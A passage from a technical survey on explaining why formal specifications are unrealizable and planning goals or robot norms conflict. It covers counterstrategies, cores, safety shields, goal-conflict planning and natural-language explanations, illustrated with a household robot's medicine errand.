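Könighofer and colleagues report that, in their experience, a counterstrategy alone does not explain why a larger specification is unrealizable, because it can be too complex for the user to learn from. They therefore find an unrealizable core first and compute a counterstrategy for that core. The same counterstrategy also defeats the full specification, since adding requirements cannot help the system.

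Removing requirements often makes the game harder to understand, because the system has more legal moves and so there are more possible plays. In the hallway, dropping the camera rule would let the user switch the camera on or off at every step, even though the setting doesn't affect the outcome. Könighofer and colleagues solve this by also removing every system variable that is irrelevant to the failure. For the hallway, that would remove the camera from the game.

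They also look for a countertrace, a fixed sequence of environment moves that defeats the system whatever it does. "The cash machine is always broken" is a countertrace for the errand. A countertrace is easier to follow because the user faces the same events in every game, but one does not always exist. Suppose the shop has two cash machines, at least one of which works, and the robot has time to try only one. The environment can win by breaking whichever machine the robot chooses. But there is no countertrace, because if the same machine were broken in every game, the robot could go to the other.

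Checking whether a countertrace exists can take too much computation, so their program uses a shortcut. It keeps track of every state the game could have reached and looks for a next move that the counterstrategy allows in all of them. If it can continue until the states repeat, it has found a countertrace. If it finds no such move, a countertrace may still exist.

They tested these simplifications on 17 variants of two hardware specifications, a bus arbiter and a buffer, with deliberately introduced errors. The variants had between 90 and 6,004 properties, and all were satisfiable but unrealizable. Minimization removed 85% of the formulas on average. The graph for one arbiter shrank from 715 nodes to five, and for another from 683 to 43. The program found countertraces for about 80% of the original specifications and for all the minimized ones, though on one large buffer the minimization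 did not finish within 40,000 seconds. The researchers found countertraces far easier to understand than full counterstrategies, but described this as a subjective impression.

One of their examples shows how a core and a countertrace work together. An arbiter decides which of two devices may use a shared bus, and it must raise a start signal whenever the bus changes hands. The designer wants the start signal to stay off as long as a certain input keeps changing. Adding this wish makes the specification unrealizable. Minimization removes 90% of the 66 formulas for the system and leaves three requirements besides the wish:

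- The first device has the bus at the beginning.
- The bus cannot change hands without a start signal.
- Infinitely often, the second device either has the bus or is not requesting it.

In the countertrace, the input keeps changing and the second device keeps requesting the bus. The start signal must therefore stay off, so the bus never passes to another device and the second device waits forever. The same method could help when an owner asks why a robot did not do something else. One could add the preferred behaviour as a requirement and, if the result is unrealizable, explain why.

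### Short strategies against safety shields

A shield is a component that corrects an agent's action when it would break a safety rule. Engineers use shields with agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour is hard to predict. But a shield cannot guarantee safety if its specification is unrealizable, meaning that the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, explain unrealizability by searching for the shortest strategy the environment can use to force a violation. Their specifications can include numbers as well as true-or-false facts.

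In their first example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the shield responds with an integer y. There are two rules:

- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2. The first choice requires the next y to be greater than 1, and the second requires that same y to be less than 2. No integer is both. Rodríguez and colleagues call this an unconditional explanation, because the environment's moves do not depend on the shield's. To find one with k steps, they ask a solver whether

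∃x₀ … xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀ … yₖ₋₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

is true, where φᵢ is the specification at step i. The formula means that some fixed sequence of environment moves breaks the specification whatever the shield does. The search starts with one step and adds more until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Rules about steps beyond the end count as satisfied, so a one-step search finds nothing in this example.

In a conditional explanation, the environment can base each move on the shield's earlier moves, so the quantifiers in the formula alternate, as in ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … This can shorten the explanation. In another example, the environment needs four steps with a fixed sequence but only two if it can react. It starts with x = 7. If the shield answers with a negative number, the rules require its next number to be greater than 9, and the environment chooses 10, which requires that number to be less than 10.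 If the shield answers with zero or more, its next number must be at most 9, and the environment chooses 18, which requires that number to be greater than 18. However, a reader has to follow two cases to understand the two-step strategy.

In a third example, a drone must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. In the unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the specification allows turbulence that is too strong for it. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from the first gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then causes a collision. The designers learn from this that their specification lets the wind change direction unrealistically fast. They could make the shield realizable by ruling out such winds.

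Rodríguez and colleagues tested their program on eight industrial benchmarks, each in two versions. With the faster of their two encodings, unconditional searches of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Conditional searches of up to ten steps took about six minutes to an hour and a half, and those of up to 20 steps finished for only half of the 16 versions. If an unconditional search fails, the shield may still be unrealizable, but a conditional search will find a strategy for any unrealizable safety specification if the step limit is high enough. Neither kind of search applies to the hallway livelock, because no finite number of steps proves that the robot will never reach its goal.

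### What a core omits and what a counterstrategy omits

For the hallway, the core contains the requirements to reconsider, which are the starting point, the rule about people and the goal. Changing the camera rule would not help. But the core contains nothing about the person who is always there. An owner who saw the counterstrategy might object that nobody stands in a hallway all day, and could add the assumption that the robot infinitely often senses nobody. With this assumption, the robot could wait beside r5, cross when the way was clear and reach the goal, with all four instructions unchanged.

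The counterstrategy, however, does not show which norms are relevant. With one unreliable cash machine, the same counterstrategy, in which the machine stays broken, defeats both {N1, N2, N3} and {N1, N2, N4}. An owner who saw only the counterstrategy would learn that cash was the problem, which neither core shows, but not that the robot would still be late if they consented to a card charge. To learn that, they would need the second core or a new check after giving consent.

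A counterstrategy is also easier to verify than a core. A program only has to confirm that every run the counterstrategy allows satisfies the assumptions and breaks some requirement. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a work on synthesis with large reasoning models, splits this check into one smaller problem for each assumption. Verifying a core takes a realizability check on the full set of requirements in it, and another with each single requirement left out.

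The core and the counterstrategy therefore work best together, with the core computed first. The core limits the game to the conflicting norms, and the counterstrategy then shows how the environment can force a violation of at least one of them. If there are several cores, this shows only one of the conflicts, and the owner may have to repeat the process after resolving it.

### Weakening norms and changing assumptions

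*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes how to make a specification realizable by either strengthening the assumptions about the environment or weakening the requirements on the system. Dropping a requirement altogether is the most extreme form of weakening and often gives up more than necessary.

Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a controller for a pump in a coal mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification is realizable because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When the system observes both at once, that assumption fails, and without it the two pump rules form an unrealizable core. Dropping either rule restores realizability, but the resulting controllers are crude. Without the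 methane rule the pump runs all the time, and without the water rule it never runs.

A better repair changes the water rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". This keeps the original behaviour except when both dangers are present. The core identifies the two rules that clash, but someone still has to work out how to weaken one of them.

Sometimes weakening the assumption is enough. In another of their examples, an arbiter must eventually grant every request for a bus but must grant nothing while the bus is locked. The specification assumes that the bus is never locked, and then someone locks it. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues instead assume that a locked bus is always eventually unlocked. The arbiter can wait until then to grant requests, so no requirement has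 to be dropped. In their five case studies, their learning method found repairs that preserved every original requirement.

Other programs use counterstrategies without showing them to anyone. After an unexpected event, *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs a shield's specification by weakening it step by step. It uses a counterstrategy to reject each unrealizable candidate and stops at the first realizable one.

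A program cannot always choose between repairs by logic alone. In the mine, it could weaken the methane rule instead, so that the pump runs whenever the water is high, even in methane. Both repairs are realizable, and neither preserves strictly more of the original requirements than the other. Anyone who knows that methane can explode would keep the methane rule, but the formulas do not include that fact. Georgescu and colleagues therefore keep such alternatives and leave the choice to a person who understands the mine.

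## Planning experiments on which goals and norms cannot be met together

The solvers and synthesis tools described so far work on formulas. An automated planner works on a planning task, which consists of an initial state, a set of goals, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goals hold. In the medicine errand, the robot can pick up the medicine, pay, queue at the service desk or walk home, and bringing the medicine home (N1) is a natural goal. If the other norms can become goals too, "no compliant plan" means that no sequence of actions reaches all five goals. An explanation must then identify goals that the robot cannot reach together.

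Planners call a task oversubscribed when the agent lacks the time, money or fuel to reach every goal. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, divides the goals into hard goals, which every plan must reach, and soft goals, which a plan may miss. Her main example is a Mars rover that should collect and upload six data samples with a limited battery and memory. The samples have ten minimal conflicts, each involving two or three of them. In one, the rover cannot deliver both an image of an icy area and a soil sample from a rock on the other side of the map. In the errand, all five norms are soft goals.

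### Turning norms into goals

A planner cannot check N2 (never leave with unpaid goods) from the last state of a plan alone, because a violation may have happened earlier. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues solve this by tracking the norm's status in each state. They write the norm in LTL on finite runs and convert it into an automaton, a machine that reads the states of a run one by one and accepts or rejects the run. For N2, the automaton needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept", moves to "broken" if the robot is ever outside with unpaid medicine, and stays there. N2 then becomes the goal that the automaton is in "kept" when the plan ends.

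In the modified task, the planner alternates between one action of the robot and one cost-free step of each automaton. A plan may end only when every automaton has processed the last action. Each automaton also needs a next step after a violation, because otherwise the planner would discard any plan that broke one norm without determining which other norms that plan could satisfy.

Some norms depend only on whether the robot ever performs a certain kind of action. For example, if the owner cannot be reached during the errand, N3 (no charge without consent) reduces to a ban on charging the card. A planner can handle such "action-set" properties with a flag that records whether the robot has performed such an action, so they need no automaton.

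### What the owner would have to give up

A minimal unsolvable goal subset is a minimal conflict among the soft goals, with the hard goals always in force. For the errand, these subsets are {N1, N2, N3} and {N1, N2, N4}.

Eifler uses them to answer a person who looks at a proposed plan and asks why it does not achieve some goals Q. The answer has the form "to satisfy Q you have to forgo A". If T is the set of goals that the plan does achieve, the answer consists of the smallest sets among

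{ G \ Q : G is a minimal conflict and G ⊆ Q ∪ T }

where G \ Q means the members of G that are not in Q, and "smallest" means that no other set on the list is contained in it. The person has to give up at least one goal from each of these sets.

Suppose the robot proposes to go home without the medicine, and the owner asks why it can't bring the medicine and obey the other norms too. Here Q is {N1}, and the robot's plan obeys the other four norms. Removing N1 from the two conflicts leaves {N2, N3} and {N2, N4}. The owner must therefore give up one norm from each pair to get the medicine, either N2 alone or both N3 and N4 (home by six).

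The answer depends on the proposed plan as well as the question:

| Proposed plan | Goals the owner asks about | What the owner would have to forgo |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without the medicine | N1 | N2 or N3, and N2 or N4 |
| Charge the card and arrive late | N3 | N1 or N2 |
| Queue, give up, arrive late with nothing | N4 | Nothing |
| Queue, give up, arrive late with nothing | N1 | N2 or N3 |
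| Queue, give up, arrive late with nothing | N1 and N4 | N2 |

In the third row, the goals under discussion do not conflict, so the robot could have been home by six without breaking any norm it obeyed. The fourth row is correct but easy to misread. Consent would be enough to bring the medicine home only because this plan is already late. An owner who also cares about the deadline has to include it in the question, as in the last row, and then learns that the robot could bring the medicine home on time only by taking it without paying.

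If the owner insists on all five norms from the start, no plan exists for the owner to ask about. Eifler's method then lists every minimal conflict among the required goals, because the owner must resolve them all before a plan can exist.

A planner can use each conflict to answer several questions. For example, {N1, N2, N3} implies that every plan that brings the medicine home and obeys N2 violates N3, and that every plan that obeys N2 and N3 does not bring the medicine home. Eifler and her co-authors call such relations plan-property dependencies. A conflict with k members implies 2ᵏ − 1 of them, one for each non-empty choice of Q, so a planner can compute the conflicts in advance and then answer questions immediately.

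*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* answers the same kind of question by generating one alternative plan that does what the person asked for and comparing it with the original plan. Eifler objects that some of the differences may have nothing to do with the question. For example, if the alternative were to take the medicine without paying and with the camera on, the comparison would include a violation of N5, which the robot could easily avoid. An answer based on conflicts includes only what every alternative plan has in common.

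Temporal norms work in the same way. In a transport example from Eifler and colleagues, two trucks with limited fuel deliver packages, and someone asks why package P1 does not arrive before package P2. The answer is that delivering P1 first would require either a truck to load P1 more than once or truck T1 to use a particular road. Loading a package only once and delivering one package before another are both temporal properties.

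### Searching sets of goals

Deciding whether one set of goals rules out another is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. The simplest way to find all the conflicts is to call a planner on one set of goals after another, using monotonicity to skip sets that earlier answers have settled. The search can start from the full set and remove goals, or from the empty set and add them.

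On the errand, starting from all five norms takes nine planner calls, for the six unsatisfiable cores and the three maximal satisfiable subsets. Starting from the empty set takes 28, because the search has to test all 26 satisfiable groups as well as the two conflicts. Starting from the empty set takes fewer calls when resources are so scarce that few goals fit together. Planners also usually find a plan faster than they can prove that none exists, which favours starting from the empty set.

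Separate planner calls repeat much of the same work, since the robot's possible actions are the same each time. Eifler and colleagues developed two methods that explore the reachable states only once. The symbolic method stores all of them in a binary decision diagram and tests a set of goals by checking whether any stored state satisfies it. The branch-and-bound method visits states individually and keeps a list of the largest sets of goals achieved so far. It abandons a state if nothing reachable from there could add to the list. In the errand, going home empty-handed satisfies N2 to N5. Once the method has recorded this, it can ignore a state where the robot is walking home late without the medicine, since the robot can then satisfy at most N2, N3 and N5. At the end, the list contains the maximal satisfiable subsets, from which the conflicts can be computed using the duality with minimal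 correction sets.

### How many tasks the programs could analyse

Eifler tested these methods on 1,443 tasks from the International Planning Competition, which include elevator control, logistics and the card game FreeCell. She made every goal soft and limited the cost of a plan to 25%, 50% or 75% of the lowest known cost of reaching all the goals. Each program had 30 minutes and four gigabytes of memory to find all the minimal conflicts in a task.

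| Method | Solved at 25% | Solved at 50% | Solved at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planner calls, adding goals | 895 | 644 | 534 |
| Symbolic method, adding goals | 1,083 | 836 | 710 |
| Branch-and-bound | 1,116 | 859 | 719 |

A leading planner for oversubscribed tasks solved 1,059, 828 and 748 tasks, though it only had to find one plan that achieved as many goals as possible. Finding every conflict was therefore about as feasible as finding a single best plan. The symbolic method tended to do better on tasks with up to about 15 goals, and branch-and-bound on tasks with more.

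About half of the tasks had no more than six minimal conflicts, but between 119 and 165 tasks, depending on the budget, had over 100. The largest number was 74,613, in a task where a robot carries balls between rooms. That is the number of ways to choose six things from 22, so the budget probably allowed the robot to carry any five balls but not six.

These goals were all simple facts about the final state. Eifler and colleagues also measured how temporal properties affect planning performance in four domains: stacking blocks, delivering packages with limited fuel (NoMystery), operating Mars rovers, and buying and transporting goods (TPP). They first encoded the same action-set properties both with simple flags and with automata. Planning with automata was often somewhat slower, but it did not solve systematically fewer tasks. A program can therefore use automata, the more general method,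 for all norms with little loss in performance.

Properties that really depended on order or timing were harder. With one such property, the symbolic method solved ten block-stacking tasks, four NoMystery tasks, seven rover tasks and ten TPP tasks. With four properties, it solved two in each of the first three domains and all ten in TPP. The researchers consider the method reasonably effective for up to four or five properties. That seems generous outside TPP, although they deliberately made the tasks large enough to be difficult. Five norms are manageable in a task as small as the errand, but these programs could fail to solve tasks for a household robot with a detailed model of its surroundings and twenty temporal norms.

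### The horizon problem

Other planners translate a task into logic and use a solver to search for a plan of a fixed length, called the horizon. If the formula for k steps is unsatisfiable, there is no plan with exactly k steps. If the formulas for every length up to k are unsatisfiable, there is no plan of up to k steps, but a longer one may still exist.

A horizon that is too short can therefore produce false conflicts, as bounded encodings of temporal logic do. Suppose the errand has ten-minute steps and a horizon of six steps. Waiting at the service desk takes four steps and walking home takes three, so no plan within the horizon brings paid medicine home. The solver would report {N1, N2} as a minimal conflict, and the owner would conclude that neither consent nor a later deadline could help, although both together would. With a horizon of seven steps, the solver finds the plan that charges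 the card and reports the two true conflicts.

Methods based on exploring reachable states avoid this problem. They stop only when they have accounted for every state within the budget, which is part of the task. A program with a horizon needs a separate argument that longer plans cannot help.

One such argument is a completeness threshold, a length beyond which searching is pointless. If a plan visits the same state twice, the agent can skip everything in between, so the shortest plan never repeats a state and has fewer steps than the task has states. With temporal norms, a state must include the positions of all the automata, since skipping part of a run could otherwise change which norms it satisfies. However, the number of states grows exponentially. Bongartz (2018), in *Explaining Unsolvable Planning Tasks with Unsatisfiable Cores*, gives the example of a puzzle on a three-by-three board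 where each square is either filled or free. Even this small puzzle has 2⁹ = 512 states.

Bongartz found a way to stop earlier by examining the cores. His program forbids repeated states and, at each horizon, computes all the minimal conflicts among facts about the initial state and the goals. If a conflict contains only initial facts, no plan from the initial state can run that many steps without repeating a state. If it contains only goals, no plan of that length can reach them from any state. In either case longer plans are also impossible, so the task is unsolvable if no shorter plan has worked. If every conflict contains both initial facts and goals, the program has to try a longer horizon.

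This at least halves the longest horizon needed. In an unsolvable task, no state reachable from the start can also lead to the goals. Either the reachable states or the states that can lead to the goals must therefore make up at most half of all states, and a path within that group that never repeats a state can visit no more than that half. The reduction can be much greater in practice. For the three-by-three puzzle, the program proved the task unsolvable at a horizon of five. Without the cores, a solver reached a horizon of 332 within a minute and still could not rule out a longer plan. Even so, SymPA, a planner designed to detect unsolvable tasks, was faster overall and solved tasks that Bongartz's program could not.

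Unsolvability certificates are another way to rule out plans of every length. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced them to planning in 2017. A simple certificate is a set of states that includes the initial state, includes no state that satisfies the goals, and that no action can leave. For the errand, one such set contains every state in which the robot has no cash and either has not paid for the medicine or has charged the card without consent. The robot starts in this set. It has no way to obtain cash, and paying by card keeps it in the set, so it can never leave. If it gets home with the medicine from any of these states, it has violated N2 or N3.

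Anyone can check this argument one action at a time, without considering how long a plan might be. Certificates for realistic tasks are much harder to read. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, point out that the certificates are not meant for human readers and contain no information about how to make a task solvable. A robot could still use one to verify a conflict before telling its owner.

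### Why raw cores are hard to read

Besides the goals, a solver's formula for a planning task includes the preconditions and effects of every action at every step, along with everything the action leaves unchanged. One of Bongartz's smallest examples, a row of four squares with a single type of move, has 24 possible actions to encode at each step. A minimal conflict within such a formula could include a rule that a certain square does not change when a peg jumps elsewhere.

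It could also include formulas that are needed only to make the encoding work. The encoding numbers the actions and limits the choice at each step to those numbers. Without that limit, the solver could choose a number that matches no action and make any change to the world. The limit is therefore part of the reason that no plan exists, but it would not help someone waiting for medicine understand why.

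Bongartz made the action formulas hard constraints, like D in earlier sections, so that they could not appear in the conflicts. He did this mainly to reduce computing time. When he let the solver remove any formula, it did not finish even the first horizon within a minute.

The remaining conflicts were short but often unhelpful. In one task, three people had to pass through a network of locations without using any location twice. The program reported that one person could not continue from their starting location for six steps. For two puzzles, it reported only "All plans have been considered." It also looked for actions the agent could not perform, but nearly all it found were obviously impossible in the initial state. Bongartz had more success with the largest solvable parts of a task. For a sliding-tile puzzle, the program found that ignoring one tile's target position made the rest solvable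 in four steps, which a person could not easily see from the board.

These examples suggest that the choice of removable formulas matters more than minimality. Bongartz let his program remove facts about where things were, and the explanations it produced were about those locations. If the norms are removable instead, every member of a conflict is a rule that the owner could reconsider. Bongartz did not test the explanations on people and wrote that only a survey could show whether they help.

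### How much more time or money would be enough

An owner who learns that N1, N2 and N4 conflict may ask why. Eifler and colleagues answer with the smallest change to a resource or time limit that removes the conflict. They call a task a relaxation of the original if it allows every plan the original allows and possibly more. A relaxation explains a conflict if it removes the conflict and no smaller relaxation does.

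In one example, a rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, and cannot deliver both samples. The conflict disappears if the upload window opens at 1 or closes at 7. Opening at 3 and closing at 7 would also work, but this is not a minimal change because closing at 7 is enough by itself.

For the errand, moving the deadline from six o'clock to ten past six resolves {N1, N2, N4} but not {N1, N2, N3}. Having enough cash to pay for the medicine resolves both. These explanations include quantities that a minimal conflict lacks, and an owner could easily decide that ten minutes do not matter.

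Removing a conflict in this way may help less than it seems to. Eifler shows this with her Mars rover, which cannot deliver both the image of the ice and the soil sample from the rock if it starts with eight units of energy. With nine it can deliver both, but only if it gives up the other four samples. Larger conflicts that contain the same two samples have replaced the original one. A robot that says one more unit of energy would be enough should therefore also say which samples it could then deliver together.

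Finding these relaxations requires recomputing the conflicts for each possible battery level or time window. The researchers compared a program that starts over each time with two that reuse earlier results. One carries over the sets of goals it has already achieved, while the other continues the search from the states it previously could not reach. Each problem had a time limit of two hours.

| Problems | Total | Starting afresh | Reusing achieved goals | Continuing the search |
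|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resources (four domains) | 160 | 61 | 81 | 52 |
| Time windows (three domains) | 408 | 205 | 220 | 293 |

A slightly longer time window usually adds only a few new states, so continuing the search saves a lot of work. Extra fuel makes many new actions and orders of actions possible, and the saved search then becomes too large. In the domain most like the errand, a parent's afternoon of shopping and family activities with fixed time windows, continuing the search solved 53 of 72 problems, compared with 35 when starting afresh. With two-hour limits, a robot would probably have to prepare many of these answers in advance.

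### Looking for the step that fails

Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) explain unsolvability by identifying an unreachable subgoal instead of listing conflicting goals. They simplify the task by ignoring some of its facts until a plan exists, and find subgoals that every plan for the simplified task must reach. They then look for one that is unreachable in the original task.

If all five norms are hard goals and the simplified errand ignores whether the robot has cash, the robot can pay at the till and be home before six. Every compliant plan in this version includes a moment when the robot is still in the shop and has paid for the medicine without charging the card. In the real errand, the robot can never reach that moment. It could therefore tell its owner that complying with all five norms would have required paying at the till, which it was unable to do.

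This may be closer than a list of three norms to how people explain a failed errand, because it identifies the step at which compliance became impossible. But it doesn't identify which norms the owner could relax. The camera norm is a hard goal like the others, and the explanation doesn't show that dropping it would not help. The method also can't calculate how much cash would have been enough because, as Eifler and colleagues observe, it ignores facts altogether instead of changing them by degrees. To fix the problem, the owner would need the minimal conflicts to know which norms to reconsider, and the relaxations to know how much to change.

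## Robot demonstrations that put the conflict into words

A minimal conflict written in temporal logic doesn't help an owner who can't read temporal logic. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that takes a person's instructions to a robot in ordinary English and, if the robot cannot carry out all of them, replies in English with the ones that conflict. The paper describes it as among the first systems to do both. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) extends the system and describes each step.

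### From a command to formulas

Given a command such as "Go to the hallway", general-purpose language software labels the words and works out the structure of the sentence. Commands have no stated subject, so the software adds one, which the system takes to be the robot. The system then looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database that groups verbs by meaning and lists the details each group needs. For "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms", these are who carries, what they carry, where from and where to. Replacing "carry" with "lug" or "haul" would give the same result.

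A template for each kind of command then produces the formulas. "Go to the hallway" produces three:

- ¬visited: at the start, the robot has not visited the hallway.
- G (X visited ↔ (visited ∨ X hallway)): at the next step the robot counts as having visited the hallway if it already did so before, or if it is there at that step.
- G F visited: again and again, the robot has visited the hallway.

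The third formula expresses a single visit in an odd way because the synthesis program accepts only GR(1) specifications, whose goals must be met repeatedly, forever. The template therefore records the visit. Once the robot has entered the hallway, "visited" stays true, so the goal continues to be met without another visit.

The opposite command, "Don't go to the hallway", needs a different template. Negating the goal would only require the robot to repeatedly have no memory of visiting the hallway, so the system instead writes G ¬hallway, which means the robot must never be in the hallway.

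The synthesis program then looks for a controller that satisfies all the formulas. If none exists, the system finds a minimal core with a SAT solver or repeated realizability checks.

### The generation tree

To translate the core back into English, the system uses a generation tree that it recorded for each of the user's sentences. The sentence is at the root, with short descriptions below it and the formulas at the leaves. The tree for "Go to the lounge" has two branches. One is labelled "Visit lounge" and leads to the recurring goal and the memory rule. The other states that the robot has not visited the lounge at the start, and leads to the first formula. For each formula in a core, the system follows the tree back up to the description and the sentence.

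Lignos and colleagues illustrate this with three instructions: don't go to the kitchen, visit the kitchen, and always activate your camera. The core contains the ban on the kitchen, the recurring goal and the memory rule for the kitchen. The user never wrote the memory rule and would not recognise it, but the tree attaches it to the instruction to visit the kitchen, so the reply mentions only the two kitchen instructions. The reply omits the camera instruction because it plays no part in the conflict.

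Bongartz kept such encoding formulas out of his conflicts by making them hard constraints. Excluding them is unnecessary with a generation tree, because each formula has a sentence that represents it.

### A robot in a hospital

The descriptions in the middle of the tree are most useful when one sentence produces many rules. In the main example, a hospital robot receives four instructions:

1. Keep the camera off in all restricted areas.
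2. Stay out of the lounge.
3. Begin in the central hall.
4. Keep the camera on at all times.

Every area except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen is restricted, so the first instruction becomes nine rules, one for each restricted area. The reply lists all four instructions as part of the problem, but it includes only three of the first instruction's nine rules, those for the central, north and west halls.

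These are the right rules. The camera must be on by the robot's first move, and after that move the robot can only be in one of the three halls, where the camera must be off, or in the lounge, which it must avoid. All four instructions are needed for the conflict. Without the second, the robot could switch on its camera while moving into the lounge. Without the third, it could start in the closet and stay there with the camera on. The reply's statement under the second instruction that the robot does not begin in the lounge is redundant, because the robot begins in the central hall.

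The user receives the list of instructions and rules but not the reasoning that connects them. Lignos and colleagues explain that reasoning to their readers in a separate paragraph, but a user with only the list might well wonder what the lounge has to do with the camera.

Another limitation is that the system analyses one goal at a time. In a second example, the robot starts in the closet and must carry meals from the kitchen to all six patient rooms without entering any public room, but the central hall is public. The system explains only why the robot cannot deliver to the first room. A user who removed that room from the list might then receive the same explanation for another.

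If the instructions are satisfiable but unrealizable, the system has the user play the robot in a game against a hostile environment. Lignos and colleagues chose the game because even a person can find it hard to summarise why such a task fails.

The tree also lets the robot answer "What are you doing?" while it works. In one example, the robot must go to the kitchen but stay out of the dining room, which is on the shortest route. It takes a longer route and, when asked, replies that it is trying to visit the kitchen. The reply doesn't explain the detour because it is based only on the current goal, not the prohibition.

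### What the user study tested

Lignos and colleagues also ran a user study where fourteen people played a video game about search and rescue. Each player had to direct a simulated robot through fourteen rooms and have it defuse any bombs, without hints about which words it understood. The researchers excluded 69 of the 628 commands, including jokes and typing errors. The robot understood 94.1% of the remaining 559.

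The study tested whether the robot could interpret people's commands, but didn't test how well people understood its explanations. Every command the robot could interpret led to a working controller, so none produced an explanation of a conflict. Players did benefit from simpler feedback. For example, when the robot replied that it didn't know how to "walk", they found another verb, such as "go".

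The hospital examples show that the whole pipeline works and can pick out the right sentences. They don't test whether people understand the result, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and already knew what was wrong with them.

### Asking the shopping robot why

The hospital robot explains in advance why it cannot follow its instructions, while the ShopWorld robot of Kasenberg and colleagues answers questions afterwards about what it did. The ShopWorld robot's norms have priorities and weights. It never breaks a higher-priority norm to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are, and it uses the weights to choose among norms of equal priority.

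In the main example, the shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford either but not both. Its first norm is to leave with as many things as possible. Its second, which has higher priority, is not to steal. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

The owner's question becomes an LTL formula. In a simpler version of the shop, with only one item for sale, "Why didn't you leave the store with it?" becomes

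Why G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding)?

The program first checks whether the formula is true of what the robot did. If it is, the program looks for any run that would make the formula false, whatever norms that run breaks. If such runs exist, it finds the best of them by adding the opposite of the formula as a new norm with the highest priority and planning again. It then compares the norms broken in the two runs. There are therefore three kinds of answer to a why-question:

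| Question | What the program finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | The robot did buy something | It bought the glasses |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | No run includes both purchases | It was impossible |
| Why didn't you leave with everything? | The best such run includes a theft | It could have, but only by breaking more important rules |

After the third answer, the owner can ask how the robot would have done it. The robot replies that it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left. When the owner asks which rule this would have broken, the robot replies that it would not have paid for the glasses.

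For the medicine errand, this comparison would explain the robot's choice, which a minimal conflict doesn't do. With equal priorities and the weights used earlier (10 for N2, 3 for N1, and 2 each for N3 and N4), the robot goes home without the medicine, for a total violation weight of 3. If the owner asks why, the robot can point to the best alternative, which is to charge the card and arrive late, for a total of 4. The owner can then work out that consent would have changed the choice. Because the alternative is the best available, it doesn't include needless violations such as switching on the camera. But comparing two plans doesn't prove that every plan breaks a norm.

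### Minimal evidence

The program also computes evidence for each violation it reports. The evidence is a set of pairs, each consisting of a time and a fact that held at that time. Kasenberg and colleagues define the minimal evidence that a run τ violates a formula φ as the smallest set E such that

- every pair in E is true of τ, and
- every run of which E is true violates φ.

A theft takes only three pairs, as in the medicine errand: at one moment the robot was outside, holding something it had not bought.

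Proving that something never happened takes more evidence. Suppose the robot picks up the object, buys it and leaves, passing through four states numbered 0 to 3. To prove that it never left the store with the object still on the shelf, we need one fact about each state. For state 0, we need the fact that the robot had not left, and for state 3, the fact that the object was not on the shelf. Either fact works for states 1 and 2, so there are four smallest sets of facts.

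Evidence that an "eventually" norm failed therefore grows with the length of the run. A person would say that the object was off the shelf from the moment the robot picked it up, which covers three of the four pairs. The robot's answers use only the broken norms and the objects involved, not yet the times.

The sufficient reasons that Fionda and colleagues compute for a violation are sets of the same kind, but they only have to be minimal, not the smallest possible. A program can find one by trying to remove each fact in turn, with one solver call per fact. Checking that a given set is minimal is Dᴾ-complete, as is checking a minimal conflict in propositional logic.

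Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their use of minimal evidence assumes a listener who understands the norm perfectly but did not see what the robot did. Their method also requires an environment without chance events, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. A separate study with crowd workers compared ways of wording the dialogues, so it did not test the explanation method itself.

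### When the request is impossible

If no run does what the owner asked about, the robot replies only that it was impossible. The program does not determine what about the environment makes the request impossible, and Kasenberg and colleagues themselves call such reasoning "conspicuously absent".

A minimal conflict could explain why the robot in the shop cannot buy both the glasses and the watch, but only if it included facts. Its members would be the robot's money and the two prices. A conflict among norms alone would not explain this, because the robot cannot afford both items whatever the norms are.

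Nobody has built such a system for ShopWorld, but the medicine errand can illustrate how one might work. Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't obey all five norms. No run obeys all five, so the ShopWorld program would reply that it was impossible. Since the owner is asking for all five norms, a solver could keep them fixed and treat only the three facts as removable. The minimal conflicts are again {no cash, no consent} and {no cash, long wait}. If each fact had a phrase attached, as the formulas in a generation tree do, the robot could answer, "I had no cash, so I could only pay by card. You hadn't agreed to that, and the queue would have made me late anyway." From the correction sets, it could add that cash would have been enough, and that without cash it would have needed both consent and a shorter queue.

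### Language models as translators

Systems with hand-written templates can handle only the phrases their designers prepared for. Several recent systems use language models to translate into or out of logic, but still use a solver to find the conflict.

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) translates engineers' requirements into LTL with language models small enough to run on a local computer. If a solver finds the formulas unsatisfiable, the tool highlights the conflicting requirements for the engineer and displays the unsatisfiable core. It also returns both to the model, which tries to resolve the conflict.

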